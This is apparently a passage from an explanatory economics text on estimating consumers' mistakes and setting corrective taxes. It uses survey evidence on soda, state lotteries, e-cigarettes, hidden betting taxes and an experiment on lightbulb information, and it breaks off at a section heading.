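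CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?* summarizes a 2017 draft whose sample covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013. After fees, advisers' returns were 3% a year below the market's, similar to their clients'. Before fees, according to the summary, advisers' returns were 0.68% below what standard models of market risk would predict, while clients' returns were 0.14% above.

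Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept investing in the same way after they had left the industry, which suggests that they did not hold such portfolios only to make their recommendations more convincing to clients. Conflicts of interest did have some effect. In an early draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), the three economists reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Differences in advisers' beliefs still explained most of the variation in what they earned from clients.

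An analyst who used these advisers as the benchmark would find almost no gap and conclude that clients were investing well. In the equation above, the client's error and the professional's error cancel out. The mistake shows up only when the researchers compare both groups with the market. The remedy also differs from the one for estate agents. A ban on commissions would stop some self-serving trades, but advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds would presumably go on recommending them.

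### When an expert's choice is a usable benchmark

Experts need to know more than their clients about the decision at hand, which a professional license doesn't guarantee. Where possible, researchers should check experts' choices against results such as infections after a birth or returns after fees. If experts make a milder version of their clients' mistake, the gap between the two groups is a lower bound on the clients' mistake. For example, if clients overvalue a fund by 3% and advisers overvalue it by 2%, the gap is only 1%. But if overconfident experts err in the opposite direction, the gap exaggerates the clients' mistake.

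The expert also has to receive the same product on the same terms as everyone else. This is easier to ensure in a shop than in a hospital, because a pharmacist who buys aspirin gets the same tablets as any other customer, whereas an obstetrician may take extra care with a colleague. Comparing experts with different specialties helps, as it did in Texas, if colleagues would treat them all equally well. To check for differences in taste, researchers can look at related choices where expertise shouldn't matter, as Bronnenberg and colleagues did with pharmacists' purchases of salt and sugar.

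When an adviser influences a client's choice, researchers need to observe clients whose advisers have different financial incentives. Otherwise they can't tell whether clients would make the same mistake with a disinterested adviser. The estate-agent comparison isn't enough, because agents who sell their own homes differ from clients in both what they know and how much of the price they keep.

Finally, even well-informed experts deciding for their own benefit may ignore how their choices affect other people. Johnson and Rehavi point out that physicians with health insurance don't pay the full cost of their care, so the best caesarean rate for society may be lower than theirs. Swedish doctors who choose broad-spectrum antibiotics for their children may likewise be right about what is best for the child while adding to antibiotic resistance. Economists can use experts' choices to help estimate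 an internality, but they need to estimate the externality separately.

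## Estimating bias from nutrition tests and self-control surveys

Experts are less useful as a benchmark for sugary drinks than for aspirin. A dietitian who knows what sugar does to the body may still drink more soda than she thinks she should, and few dietitians record their purchases for researchers. Only 24 dietitians and nutritionists took part in the survey that Allcott and colleagues used to estimate how much of Americans' soda buying is a mistake.

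The researchers measured nutrition knowledge and self-control in thousands of households and estimated how purchases vary with both, rather than comparing those 24 people's purchases with everyone else's. They then predicted what each household would buy if it had a dietitian's knowledge and no self-control problem. This hypothetical household is their normative consumer. Their main estimate is that the average American household would buy 31% less under these conditions.

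This method doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a litre of soda does. Lockwood and Taubinsky needed one in a 2017 version of the paper, where they calculated the bias as (1 − β)h, with h as the future health cost and β as the discount factor from O'Donoghue and Rabin's potato chip example. They had to take β from laboratory experiments with money or effort, take h from mostly correlational health studies, and assume that everyone had the same bias.

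### The survey

In October 2017, Nielsen sent the survey to the heads of about 60,000 households in its Homescan panel, which Bronnenberg and colleagues also used to study pharmacists. It received complete answers from 20,640 people in 18,159 households, with two adults responding in 2,481 of them. Allcott and colleagues matched the answers to each household's grocery purchases in its latest year in the panel, which was nearly always 2016.

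The survey measured nutrition knowledge with 28 questions from a standard questionnaire in public health research. Respondents had to pick the yogurt with the least sugar, for example, and name the main type of fat in olive oil. The average score was 70%, and the dietitians and nutritionists averaged 92%. Most of the questions concern fat, salt, fiber and other topics that have little to do with soda, and none covers how much harm a daily can does, so the score is only an indirect measure of beliefs about soda.

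To measure self-control, the researchers asked respondents how well this statement described them: "I drink soda pop or other sugar-sweetened beverages more often than I should." They coded "not at all" as 1, "somewhat" as 2/3, "mostly" as 1/3 and "definitely" as 0. The average was 0.77. Respondents who ran the household with another adult also rated that adult.

The remaining questions were about tastes. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they enjoyed each of seven kinds of drink, leaving health aside, and how important staying healthy was to them.

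Households in the bottom tenth for nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as many soft drinks as those in the top tenth. The gap was similarly large between people who said they "definitely" drank more than they should and people who answered "not at all". But differences in taste could explain part of these gaps. People with household incomes below $10,000 scored 12 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than people with incomes above $100,000, and they also liked soft drinks more and gave health less importance.

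### From test scores to cents per litre

To separate bias from taste, Allcott and colleagues estimated this equation:

ln(litres + 1) = τ₁ × knowledge + τ₂ × self-control + tastes + household characteristics + county + error

They measured purchases in litres per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult based on calorie needs, and added 1 to keep households that bought no soda in the data. The tastes include the importance of health, and the household characteristics include income, education, age, race, children and working hours. The estimates were −0.854 for τ₁ and −0.825 for τ₂. Among otherwise similar households, purchases were about 8% lower when the test score was 10 points higher, and about 24% lower when the self-control answer was one step better, such as "somewhat" instead of "mostly".

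To read these numbers as the effect of mistakes, the researchers made three assumptions. First, they assumed that an unbiased person would score 0.92 on the test, like the average dietitian or nutritionist, and would answer "not at all" to the self-control statement. Second, they assumed linearity, meaning that an extra point on either score has the same proportional effect on purchases at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Their plots of the data are close to straight lines. Third, they assumed unconfoundedness, meaning that households in the same county with the same measured tastes and characteristics would buy the same amount on average if none of them were biased. Allcott and colleagues call this third assumption the key weakness of their approach.

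A household with average scores of 0.70 and 0.77 shows how the calculation works:

excess from lack of knowledge = 0.854 × (0.92 − 0.70) = 0.188

excess from lack of self-control = 0.825 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.190

The total is 0.378 in logarithms. Since e^(−0.378) is about 0.69, the household would buy about 31% less than it does now. Lack of knowledge and lack of self-control contribute almost equally.

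The last step converts the excess into γ, the price cut that would lead an unbiased buyer to buy as much. At the panel's average price of $1.14 a litre and a price elasticity of 1.37:

γ ≈ $1.14 × 0.378 / 1.37 ≈ 31 cents a litre, or 0.93 cents an ounce

Allcott and colleagues estimate an average marginal bias of 0.91 cents an ounce across all households. The average household in the panel bought 156 litres a year, about 49 of which would be excess at that level of bias. By the triangle formula, the mistake costs that household about $8 a year.

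### Where the elasticity comes from

Prices and purchases can move together for reasons other than buyers' sensitivity to price. If a chain raises prices when it expects hot weather, for instance, people may buy more soda at higher prices. Allcott and colleagues therefore relied on the timing of supermarket chains' discounts. A chain tends to discount a drink in all its stores at once, and different chains do so at different times. When Safeway cuts the price of Gatorade, people who usually buy it there face a lower price than other people do. To keep local demand from distorting the estimates, the researchers used each chain's prices outside the household's own county.

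A simple comparison of prices and purchases would have given an elasticity of only 0.71, which would nearly double γ. The estimate of 1.37 may be too high, because the panel records only groceries and people who stock up when supermarket soda is cheap may buy less at restaurants. If so, their total soda drinking responds less to price than their grocery purchases do, and the true bias is larger.

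### Differences by income and between purchases and memory

Bias accounted for an estimated 37% of soda purchases among households with incomes below $10,000 and 27% among those with incomes above $100,000. The average marginal bias was 1.10 cents an ounce in the poorer group and 0.83 cents in the richer one. The regression applies the same coefficients, τ₁ and τ₂, to everyone's scores, so the difference in shares comes entirely from differences in scores. If the knowledge test is harder for poorer people for reasons unrelated to what they believe about soda, the method would exaggerate the gap.

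Because the grocery records leave out soda from restaurants and vending machines, Allcott and colleagues also asked people how many servings of each drink they had in an average week. The answers averaged 88 litres a year per person, compared with grocery purchases of 63 litres per adult in 2016. When they repeated the analysis with these reports, the share due to bias rose to 37% on average, 48% in the poorest group and 32% in the richest.

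The average marginal bias rose much more, to 2.14 cents an ounce. Everyone counts equally in the 37%, whereas the average marginal bias gives more weight to heavy drinkers, who are also more likely to say they drink too much. Heavy drinkers account for much of the total. In the same survey, according to Allcott and colleagues, someone at the 90th percentile drank 2.7 times the average and 6.5 times the median.

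The increase came mainly from self-control, whose coefficient more than doubled to −1.97, while the coefficient on knowledge barely changed. This may be because self-control matters more for a cold drink from a vending machine than for the weekly shop. It may also be because the same person reported both drinking and self-control at the same sitting. Someone who remembers three sodas from yesterday may report both a high weekly intake and a lack of self-control, which would make the two look more closely related than they are. The grocery records avoid this problem, so they provide stronger evidence on self-control, even though they miss some of what people drink. Differences between households in recorded purchases account for only about 17% of the variation in reported drinking.

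### How much the estimate moves

Allcott and colleagues tested the result by dropping controls, correcting for errors in the self-control answers, and assuming that self-control matters half or twice as much as they estimated. The table shows what each set of coefficients implies for a household with average scores.

| Version | Knowledge coefficient | Self-control coefficient | Share of purchases due to bias | γ, cents an ounce |
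|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.85 | −0.83 | 31% | 0.93 |
| No controls for tastes, health importance, income or education | −1.19 | −1.16 | 41% | 1.30 |
| Self-control corrected for measurement error | −0.66 | −1.41 | 37% | 1.15 |
| Self-control effect halved | −0.85 | −0.41 | 25% | 0.70 |
| Self-control effect doubled | −0.85 | −1.65 | 43% | 1.40 |
| Knowledge test only | −1.03 | none | 20% | 0.56 |

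Dropping controls gives a rough idea of how much unmeasured tastes might matter. Leaving out county, or characteristics such as age, race and working hours, changed the coefficients by 10% or less. Leaving out tastes, health importance, income and education made both coefficients about 40% larger. Allcott and colleagues find the small changes somewhat reassuring but concede that they are not conclusive, because all the variables together explain only 29% of the variation in purchases.

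The large change is more worrying. A rating from 0 to 10 is a crude measure of how much someone likes soda, and if crude measures of taste lower the estimated bias this much, better ones might lower it further. But the estimate could also be too low because of how the method handles education. More educated households buy less soda than less educated households with the same test scores, and the method treats that difference as taste. If educated people know things about soda that the test doesn't cover, part of the difference is bias that the estimate misses.

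The correction for measurement error uses the households where both adults responded. Suppose a couple's true average self-control is 0.7, but one adult rates it 0.8 and the other 0.6. Random errors like these make the relationship between self-control and purchases look weaker than it is. Comparing the two ratings shows how large the errors are. When the main shopper's rating of the couple was higher by 1, the other adult's was higher by only 0.586 on average, with the other variables held constant. Dividing the original coefficient of −0.825 by 0.586 gives the corrected −1.41. The researchers didn't correct for errors in measuring nutrition knowledge, because people who retake that test get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.89.

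The correction works only if the two adults' errors are unrelated to each other and to what the household buys. Couples may make the same errors, in which case the corrected figure is still too low. But if both adults judge self-control by the number of empty bottles in the kitchen, their answers will agree because both reflect what the household buys, and dividing by 0.586 would enlarge an estimate that was already too high.

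### What "more often than I should" measures

The self-control statement is meant to identify people who drink more soda than they would choose to on reflection, but people can agree with it for other reasons. Allcott and colleagues mention respondents who are doing the best they can but would aspire to something different without financial or other constraints. A nurse who drinks cola to get through night shifts might say she drinks too much, even though she would keep choosing it as long as she works nights. People may also differ in what they mean by "somewhat" or "mostly".

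The answers also depend on knowledge. Someone who thinks soda is harmless has no reason to say that they should drink less, however weak their will. When the researchers let the effect of self-control vary with the test score, self-control was more closely related to purchases among people who knew more. They estimated that the difference in log purchases between people who answered "definitely" and "not at all" was nearly twice as large at a score of 92% as at 40%. They suggest that people may need to know about the damage before they believe that they "should" cut down. The statement therefore doesn't measure willpower alone, although allowing for this pattern made little difference to γ.

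A more serious problem is that the statement is about how much soda people drink, which is also what the researchers are trying to explain. Someone who dislikes soda will answer "not at all" whether or not they have any self-control. Someone who likes it a lot drinks more, and so has more occasions to feel guilty or to hear a partner complain. If the taste ratings don't fully capture that liking, the regression will attribute some of its effect to poor self-control. The knowledge test is less open to this objection, because drinking soda doesn't cause people to get a question about olive oil wrong.

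People may also understate their self-control problems, because they deny or don't notice that they drink too much. Respondents gave themselves an average score of 0.77 and the other adult in the household 0.67. These averages cover somewhat different people, because some respondents lived without a partner, but they suggest that people more readily see the problem in someone else. Allcott and colleagues also point out that buyers may make mistakes that neither measure covers, such as not thinking about health while shopping.

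An analyst who distrusts the self-control answers entirely can use the knowledge test alone, which still implies that the household with average scores buys about 20% too much. That figure isn't a strict minimum, because knowledge and self-control are correlated, so the knowledge coefficient picks up some of the effect of self-control when self-control is left out. With the main estimate's knowledge coefficient of −0.854, lack of knowledge alone accounts for 17%.

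### Lottery tickets

*What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) applied the method to a product whose buyers might be making several kinds of mistakes. Americans spent $87 billion on state lotteries in 2019, or $679 per household. Critics see lotteries as a tax on people who are bad at math, while the lotteries' own association describes playing as entertainment.

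The researchers surveyed 2,879 people from a panel that recruits American households at random, and 2,124 of them gave usable answers to the same questions a year later. For each of the six possible sources of bias the researchers measured, the table gives the answer they expected from an unbiased person and the correlation between people's answers in the two years.

| Measure | Unbiased answer | Correlation after a year |
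|---|---|---|
| Plays the lottery too little, too much or the right amount | The right amount | 0.36 |
| Eight questions on finance and arithmetic | All correct | 0.75 |
| Reasoning about chance, such as whether heads is "due" after a run of tails | Best score in the sample | 0.63 |
| Own expected winnings compared with the average player's | No difference | 0.03 |
| Share of ticket sales paid out in prizes | 60% | 0.40 |
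| Effect of winning another $100,000 on life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.071 points | 0.34 |

To control for taste, the researchers asked how willing people were to take risks, whether playing seemed fun, and whether they enjoyed imagining a win. They predicted that unbiased people would spend 43% less on the lottery. The share of spending due to bias was 46% for people with household incomes below $50,000 and 40% for those above $100,000. Lockwood and colleagues stress that these are predictions from a regression, not causal effects. The survey answers add up to only $47 billion of spending a year, a little over half of actual sales.

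Not every mistake raises spending. The average person thought that lotteries paid out 29% of their revenue in prizes, but the true figure is 60%. Correcting this belief alone would make people spend about 10% more. People also greatly overestimated how much happier another $100,000 would make them, predicting an average gain of 2.3 points instead of 0.071. Yet the method attributes almost no spending to this error, because people who overestimated more didn't spend noticeably more than otherwise similar people. Since the method counts a mistake only if it helps predict who buys more, it can miss one that nearly everyone shares or that the survey measures badly.

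The self-control question was more balanced than the one about soda, because people could also answer that they played too little. More people chose "too little" than "too much", and 71% said they played the right amount. Lockwood and colleagues treated everyone who answered "too little" as unbiased, because those answers weren't clearly related to spending. But if "too much" is evidence of a mistake, it isn't obvious why "too little" shouldn't be. Perhaps some people who gave that answer only meant they would like to win.

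A correlation of 0.36 after a year is low for a supposedly lasting trait. To correct for this, the researchers used each person's answers in one year to predict their answers in the other, and estimated the effect of the predictable part. They dropped the question about people's own winnings, whose answers were almost unrelated across the two years. The correction raised the share due to bias only slightly, to 47%, but it changed which biases seemed to matter. The self-control coefficient rose from 0.28 to 0.71, while the coefficient on reasoning about chance fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The total share due to bias is therefore more reliable than its division between ignorance and weak self-control. An official choosing between a course in statistics and a spending limit would need to know this.

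Unlike the correction in the soda study, this one also covered the taste questions. The effect of finding the lottery fun rose from 0.61 to 1.08, which suggests that a single round of questions had captured only part of people's taste for playing. The effect of education shrank from −0.55 to −0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. The uncorrected education effect had apparently included effects of knowledge and tastes that the survey measured imprecisely, and the same may be true in the soda study. However, people were asked again a year later, so if someone who played too much in 2020 had cut back by 2021, the correction would treat that real change as measurement error.

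Lockwood and colleagues also used the results in a model of how people weigh their chances, and estimated that buyers act as if the jackpot were 221 times as likely as it is. They attributed about 30% of the excess weight to bias and the rest to things people may reasonably value, such as the pleasure of imagining a win. In the model, lotteries make people better off overall unless the bias is more than about 2.2 times the estimate.

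### Asking experts about e-cigarettes

When a product is new, researchers may not know what a well-informed person would believe about it. In *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, Allcott and Rafkin (2021) asked public health specialists and economists who had written about smoking how harmful vaping is compared with smoking cigarettes. The 137 who responded thought, on average, that vaping reduces healthy life expectancy 37% as much as smoking does. Earlier assessments had put the figure at 5% or less, and 78% of the experts were more pessimistic than that. Some said they interpreted the old evidence differently, and others pointed to new evidence or changes in the products.

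Allcott and Rafkin multiplied the experts' estimates of relative harm by earlier estimates of the internality from smoking. If smokers fail to account for $10 of harm from a certain amount of smoking, the comparable amount of vaping would have an internality of $3.70. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 10% and 60%, which would put the internality between $1 and $6. Individual experts were also unsure, with 90% confidence intervals that spanned 32 percentage points on average.

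The e-cigarette calculation requires a stronger assumption than the soda study. Allcott and colleagues observed how purchases varied with people's knowledge, whereas the e-cigarette calculation assumes that vapers overlook the same fraction of the harm as smokers. Allcott and Rafkin cite research by the economist Kip Viscusi that casts doubt on this assumption. Viscusi found that the average consumer believes vaping is 65% as harmful as smoking, well above the experts' average of 37%. If consumers act on that belief, they may vape less than they would if they were well informed. The bias would then be negative, and the correction would be a subsidy instead of a tax.

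## From a bias estimate to a corrective tax

Suppose buyers misjudge soda by 10 cents a litre, and each litre they drink costs other people 5 cents. A tax of 15 cents a litre leads them to buy what they would buy if they took all these costs into account. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, the general rule is:

optimal tax = average marginal bias + cost to others per unit

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harm to others in 1920, and behavioral economists added the bias. For American soda, Allcott and colleagues put the bias at 0.93 cents an ounce, using their surveys of nutrition knowledge and self-control. (This is slightly more than the 0.91 cents reported earlier because they weighted income groups by national income data.)

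The cost to others is mostly medical. Health simulations suggest that each ounce of soda adds about 1 cent to medical bills, and insurance covers about 85% of them, so Allcott and colleagues use an external cost of 0.85 cents per ounce. They warn that this may be too high, because workers with employer insurance may pay for the costs of obesity through lower wages, and people who die early claim less in Social Security. The figure is also an average over all drinkers, whereas the tax rule depends on the cost caused by people who would cut back. Allcott and colleagues note that nobody knows, for example, whether people on the verge of diabetes respond more to prices than others do.

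Adding the bias and the external cost gives a tax of 1.78 cents an ounce.

### When a dollar matters more to the poor

Most governments care more about an extra dollar for a poor person than for a rich one. To represent this, Allcott and colleagues give each income group a welfare weight, the value of an extra dollar for a person in that group relative to a dollar of public money. In their main calculation, a dollar counts twice as much if it goes to someone with half the after-tax income. The weight is 2.75 for people with incomes of about $5,000 and 0.31 for those with about $125,000. These weights are moral judgments that economists can't infer from what people buy.

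When drinkers make fewer mistakes, the benefit is theirs, so it is weighted by their own welfare weight. Savings on medical bills go to the public as a whole, so they count the same whoever cuts back. Allcott and colleagues therefore multiply the bias, but not the external cost, by 1 + σ. The term σ, the progressivity of the correction, measures the extent to which the benefits of fewer mistakes go to people with high welfare weights.

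People benefit more from the correction if they are more biased, buy more soda or cut back by a larger percentage. People in the poorest group buy 63 ounces a week with a bias of 1.07 cents an ounce, while those in the richest buy 30 ounces with a bias of 0.85 cents. The two groups' price elasticities are nearly the same. A small tax therefore reduces the cost of mistakes by almost three times as much for a poor person as for a rich one, and σ comes to about 0.2. Most of this is due to the difference in quantities, since σ would still be about 0.14 if rich and poor were equally biased.

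However, people who buy more soda also pay more tax. A second term, R, captures this cost:

R = (concentration of purchases among the poor + effect on earnings) / (average purchases × price elasticity)

The concentration is the covariance between welfare weights and ounces bought. The effect on earnings is small. People buy slightly more soda when they earn more, so a soda tax slightly reduces the reward for working, and the government loses some income tax revenue.

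The elasticity of demand determines how much a soda tax corrects people's choices relative to what they pay. If people respond strongly to the price, the benefit of the correction outweighs the cost to the poor. If they hardly respond, the poor pay the tax and drink about as much soda as before, so the cost to them outweighs the benefit. With a low enough elasticity, the best policy would even be a subsidy, because cheap soda would be a way of giving money to the poor.

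### The calculation for soda

If the income tax stays as it is, the optimal soda tax is approximately:

tax ≈ [bias × (1 + σ) + external cost − price × R] / (1 + R)

The average person buys 46.48 ounces a week at 3.63 cents an ounce, with an elasticity of 1.39. The concentration of purchases among the poor is 6.72 and the effect on earnings is 0.26. The calculation is then:

corrective motive = 0.93 × 1.2 + 0.85 ≈ 1.97 cents

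R = (6.72 + 0.26) / (46.48 × 1.39) ≈ 0.108

tax ≈ (1.97 − 3.63 × 0.108) / 1.108 ≈ 1.42 cents an ounce

The tax is 39% of the price, or about 17 cents on a 12-ounce can. Concern for the poor raises the value of correcting mistakes by about 0.19 cents, but the cost of the tax to them outweighs this.

The table shows how the optimal tax changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Optimal tax, cents an ounce |
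|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.42 |
| A dollar counts equally for everyone | 1.78 |
| Self-reported drinking instead of grocery records | 2.13 |
| Bias from lack of nutrition knowledge only | 1.00 |
| Self-control effect doubled | 1.93 |
| Price elasticity of 1 | 1.23 |
| Price elasticity of 2 | 1.57 |
| No bias | 0.41 |
| No bias and no external cost | −0.36 |
| Income tax also optimal | 0.41 |
| City tax, 25% of the reduction offset by shopping elsewhere | 0.97 |
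| City tax, 50% of the reduction offset by shopping elsewhere | 0.53 |

The two elasticity rows are misleading because they hold the bias fixed at 0.93 cents, even though the estimated bias depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity were 1, the same excess purchases would imply a bias of about 1.29 cents, and the formula would give a tax of about 1.6 cents instead of 1.23. So a lower elasticity would raise the optimal tax, not reduce it.

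A drinker who buys soda across the city line avoids the tax without becoming any healthier. Studies of soda taxes in Berkeley and Philadelphia found that purchases outside the city offset about half of the reduction inside it. That halves the corrective motive to 0.98 cents, while residents who keep shopping in the city still pay the tax. The resulting tax is 0.53 cents, below the 1 cent that most American cities with soda taxes charged in 2019. The Philadelphia estimate of cross-border shopping may be too high for an ordinary soda tax, since the city also taxed diet drinks and some people may have left the city to buy those. Because of cross-border shopping, Allcott and colleagues recommend statewide taxes.

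They also recommend taxing grams of sugar instead of ounces of liquid, because the sugar causes the harm. They estimate that this would increase the health benefits of a soda tax by 43%.

### Why the income tax matters

The poor might drink more soda because they have less money, or because they like it more. If the reason is money, a government can tax soda and return the revenue through lower income taxes on the poor, which undoes the burden without discouraging work any further. The soda tax would then depend only on the corrective motive, and would be 1.97 cents.

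The evidence points to the second case. When incomes in a county rise by 10%, soda purchases rise by about 2%, so poverty itself doesn't seem to make people buy more. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone had the same income, people who now earn over $100,000 would buy 184 fewer litres a year than people who now earn under $10,000. A low price for soda therefore helps people with low earning power in a way that the income tax can't fully replace.

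Under the welfare weights in the main calculation, the optimal income tax would also have much higher marginal rates than the current one, so the government would lose more revenue whenever the soda tax led someone to earn less. Together, these considerations reduce the optimal soda tax to 0.41 cents. The 1.42-cent figure is more relevant for a legislature that can't redesign the income tax at the same time.

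### Is a soda tax unfair to the poor?

In 2016, Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Philadelphia's proposed soda tax because it would fall disproportionately on low-income families. Purchase records support his premise, since households with incomes below $10,000 buy about 101 litres of sugary drinks per adult each year, twice as much as those with incomes above $100,000.

Allcott and colleagues reply that paying more tax does not necessarily make the poor worse off, because they also gain the most from drinking less. They estimate that the optimal tax would benefit Americans by an average of $7.86 per adult a year, or $2.4 billion in total. In the main estimate, the net benefit is somewhat larger for the rich than for the poor. When the estimate uses self-reported drinking, the poor gain nearly as much as the rich. Both results assume that the government shares the revenue and the medical savings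 equally among everyone.

The reply fails if the estimated bias is really a taste for soda, since the tax would then take money from people who were choosing well. But the reply doesn't depend on the poor being more biased than the rich, which is one of the survey's less certain findings. If both groups are equally biased, the formula still gives a tax of about 1.37 cents.

Politicians often answer the objection by spending the revenue on the poor, as Philadelphia did when it used part of its soda tax to expand preschool education. Allcott and colleagues argue that how the revenue is spent shouldn't affect the size of the tax. If preschool is worth funding, the city should fund it with or without a soda tax. Tying the two together also leaves preschools short of money if the tax reduces soda drinking.

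*Regressive Sin Taxes* (Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2017) shows that caring more about the poor can be a reason for a higher soda tax as well as a lower one, because it also means caring more about the poor's mistakes. Suppose a small tax costs a poor buyer $6 a year and a rich buyer $3, and the government gives each of them $4.50 back. The poor buyer is $1.50 worse off and the rich buyer $1.50 better off. If making fewer mistakes is worth $4 to the poor buyer and $2 to the rich one, their net gains are $2.50 and $3.50. Because the rich buyer gains more, giving more weight to the poor weakens the case for the tax. If both were twice as biased, fewer mistakes would be worth $8 and $4, the net gains would be $6.50 and $5.50, and giving more weight to the poor would strengthen the case.

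The American soda market resembles the version with the smaller bias. The optimal tax is 1.66 cents if the government cares only a little about inequality, and 1.10 cents if it cares so much that a dollar counts 16 times as much for someone with half the income.

### Uncertain inputs

Economists usually put estimates into formulas like these as if the estimates were exact. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) shows that this can produce harmful policies. In a simple case, a government knows how much people overbuy and estimates how much each cent of tax would reduce their purchases. The right tax, in cents, is the excess divided by the reduction per cent. If the estimated reduction is close to zero, the formula gives an enormous tax, or an enormous subsidy if the estimate has the wrong sign.

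If the true response is only as large as the standard error of its estimate, using the formula has a 30.9% chance of leaving people further from the right quantity than no tax would. This happens whenever the estimate is less than half the true response, because the tax is then more than twice what it should be or has the wrong sign.

Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend a more cautious rule, which in this case multiplies the tax by

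estimate² / (estimate² + standard error²)

If people buy 15 litres too much and each cent of tax is estimated to cut purchases by 1.5 litres, the usual formula gives a tax of 10 cents. The cautious rule gives 9 cents if the standard error of the estimated response is 0.5 litres, and 5 cents if it is 1.5 litres.

When several groups respond differently, a single tax may help some and harm others. A government that wants only to limit its expected loss in the worst case should then leave the tax unchanged, whatever the data show. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider this too timid because it ignores good evidence. For a single tax, they find that the cautious rule's expected loss is at most 10.4% higher than the loss from leaving the tax unchanged, and can be far lower when the estimates are informative.

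This kind of uncertainty hardly matters for soda. Allcott and colleagues' main elasticity estimate is 1.37 with a standard error of 0.09, so the cautious rule would reduce a simple corrective tax by less than 1%. The larger doubts, which standard errors don't cover, are about whether the survey separates bias from taste and whether grocery records represent all drinking. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume that the excess is known, or that errors in it are unrelated to errors in the response, and they leave out the distribution between rich and poor. But they advise governments to prefer an imprecise estimate to a precise one with a moderate systematic error. By that standard, better measures of taste would help more than a larger sample of the same households.

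### Taxes that buyers don't notice

A tax can correct a mistake only if buyers take the tax into account. If they notice half of it, the government has to double it. When everyone is equally attentive, the optimal tax is the average marginal bias divided by the fraction of the tax that people notice. But if half the buyers notice the whole tax and the others notice none of it, doubling it overcorrects the attentive buyers' mistake and does nothing for the rest. The problem is worse if impulsive people are both the most biased and the least attentive.

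Sellers may also have reason to hide a tax. In *Shrouded sin taxes*, Kasinger (2023) studied a 5% tax on stakes that Germany extended to online sports betting in July 2012, mainly to prevent problem gambling. Most betting agencies left the tax out of their advertised odds and deducted it only after a customer had selected a bet. At one agency, a €100 bet at odds of 3.30 appeared to pay €330, but a winner would receive €313.50.

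Kasinger collected odds on more than 80,000 sports events and compared price changes at ten agencies serving Germany with changes at agencies elsewhere. The price of a bet here is the share of the stake the agency can expect to keep, about 7% before the tax. On average, agencies passed 76% of the tax on to customers. Agencies that hid the tax passed on 90%, while those that included it in their advertised odds passed on only 16%. Because the agencies that hid the tax absorbed the other 10%, their advertised odds improved slightly, and a customer who looked only at those odds would have thought betting had become cheaper.

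In Kasinger's model, agencies can keep hiding the tax only if some customers overlook it, so persistent hiding is indirect evidence of inattention. The data are not detailed enough to show how the tax affected individual betting. But online betting revenue in Germany kept growing much as it did in other European countries, which suggests the tax had little corrective effect.

Kasinger recommends requiring agencies to advertise prices with the tax included. Research summarized in Chicago Booth Review's *Sin Taxes Work Best When They’re Put on a Price Tag* (2022) likewise found that a tax is more likely to reduce demand when the shelf price reflects it than when shops add it at the checkout. American cities generally collect soda taxes from distributors, partly so that whatever the distributors and shops pass on appears in the shelf price.

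## Experiments that inform buyers and measure changed choices

The soda estimate could be wrong if households that know more about nutrition also have different tastes. Researchers can avoid this problem with an information experiment, in which they give a random group of buyers facts about a product and compare their choices with those of other buyers. Haaland, König and Roth note that such experiments are becoming more common in leading social science journals.

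### From a change of mind to a bias

Suppose a shopper would pay $1 more for an efficient lightbulb than for an ordinary one. She then learns how much electricity it saves, and would now pay $3 more. If the facts removed her mistake and changed nothing else, she had been undervaluing the efficient bulb by $2:

undervaluation = willingness to pay after the information − willingness to pay before it

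In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) call information that meets this condition a pure nudge. They took the idea from a 2009 study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, who posted tax-inclusive prices in a supermarket and assumed that shoppers who saw them chose correctly.

The condition can fail in two ways. If people don't understand, believe or remember the facts, part of the mistake remains and the estimate is too small. If the facts also act as a sales pitch, or make people think only about electricity, the estimate is too large.

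In an ideal experiment, researchers would first ask buyers what they believe and what they would pay, with real money at stake. They would then show the facts to a random group, show the others something equally long but irrelevant, and measure everyone's willingness to pay again. They would also test whether people had understood the facts, and later check whether they still remembered them. The lightbulb and car experiments described below each include most, but not all, of these steps.

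### Lightbulbs with real money at stake

In 2010, most American households still used incandescent bulbs. Compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs) used a quarter of the electricity, lasted about eight times as long and saved around $5 a year each, but people had put them in only 28% of the sockets that could hold one. Some people disliked CFLs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up. Others may not have known or thought about the savings. The reason people didn't use CFLs mattered for policy because a 2007 law set efficiency standards that ruled out traditional incandescents, and the government's case for the standards relied heavily on the money consumers would save.

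Allcott and Taubinsky ran an online experiment with 1,533 people from a panel that recruits Americans at random. Each participant received $10 to spend and made 15 choices between a package with one CFL and a package with four incandescents, at prices ranging from a free CFL and $10 incandescents to the reverse. Both packages normally sold for about $4, though the researchers didn't mention this. A participant who chose the CFL at equal prices, but switched as soon as the incandescents were $1 cheaper, valued the CFL package at about 50 cents more than the incandescents.

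After reading two screens of information, participants made the 15 choices again. The researchers then picked one of the 30 choices at random, shipped the bulbs and let the participant keep the change. Because any choice could count, participants had reason to make each one honestly.

The main screen compared the cost of eight years of light. Incandescents cost $56, including $48 for electricity, and a CFL cost $16, including $12 for electricity. Participants then had to type in the difference. On the first try, 64% correctly entered $40, and 89% had done so by the end, after the program gave the answer to those who still needed it. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

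Before receiving the information, participants valued the CFL at an average of $2.90 more than the incandescents. The information raised their willingness to pay for the CFL by an average of $2.30. At equal prices, 77% of informed participants chose the CFL, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. About a third of informed participants raised their valuation by $1 to $10, while many others didn't change it.

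### A subsidy but not a ban

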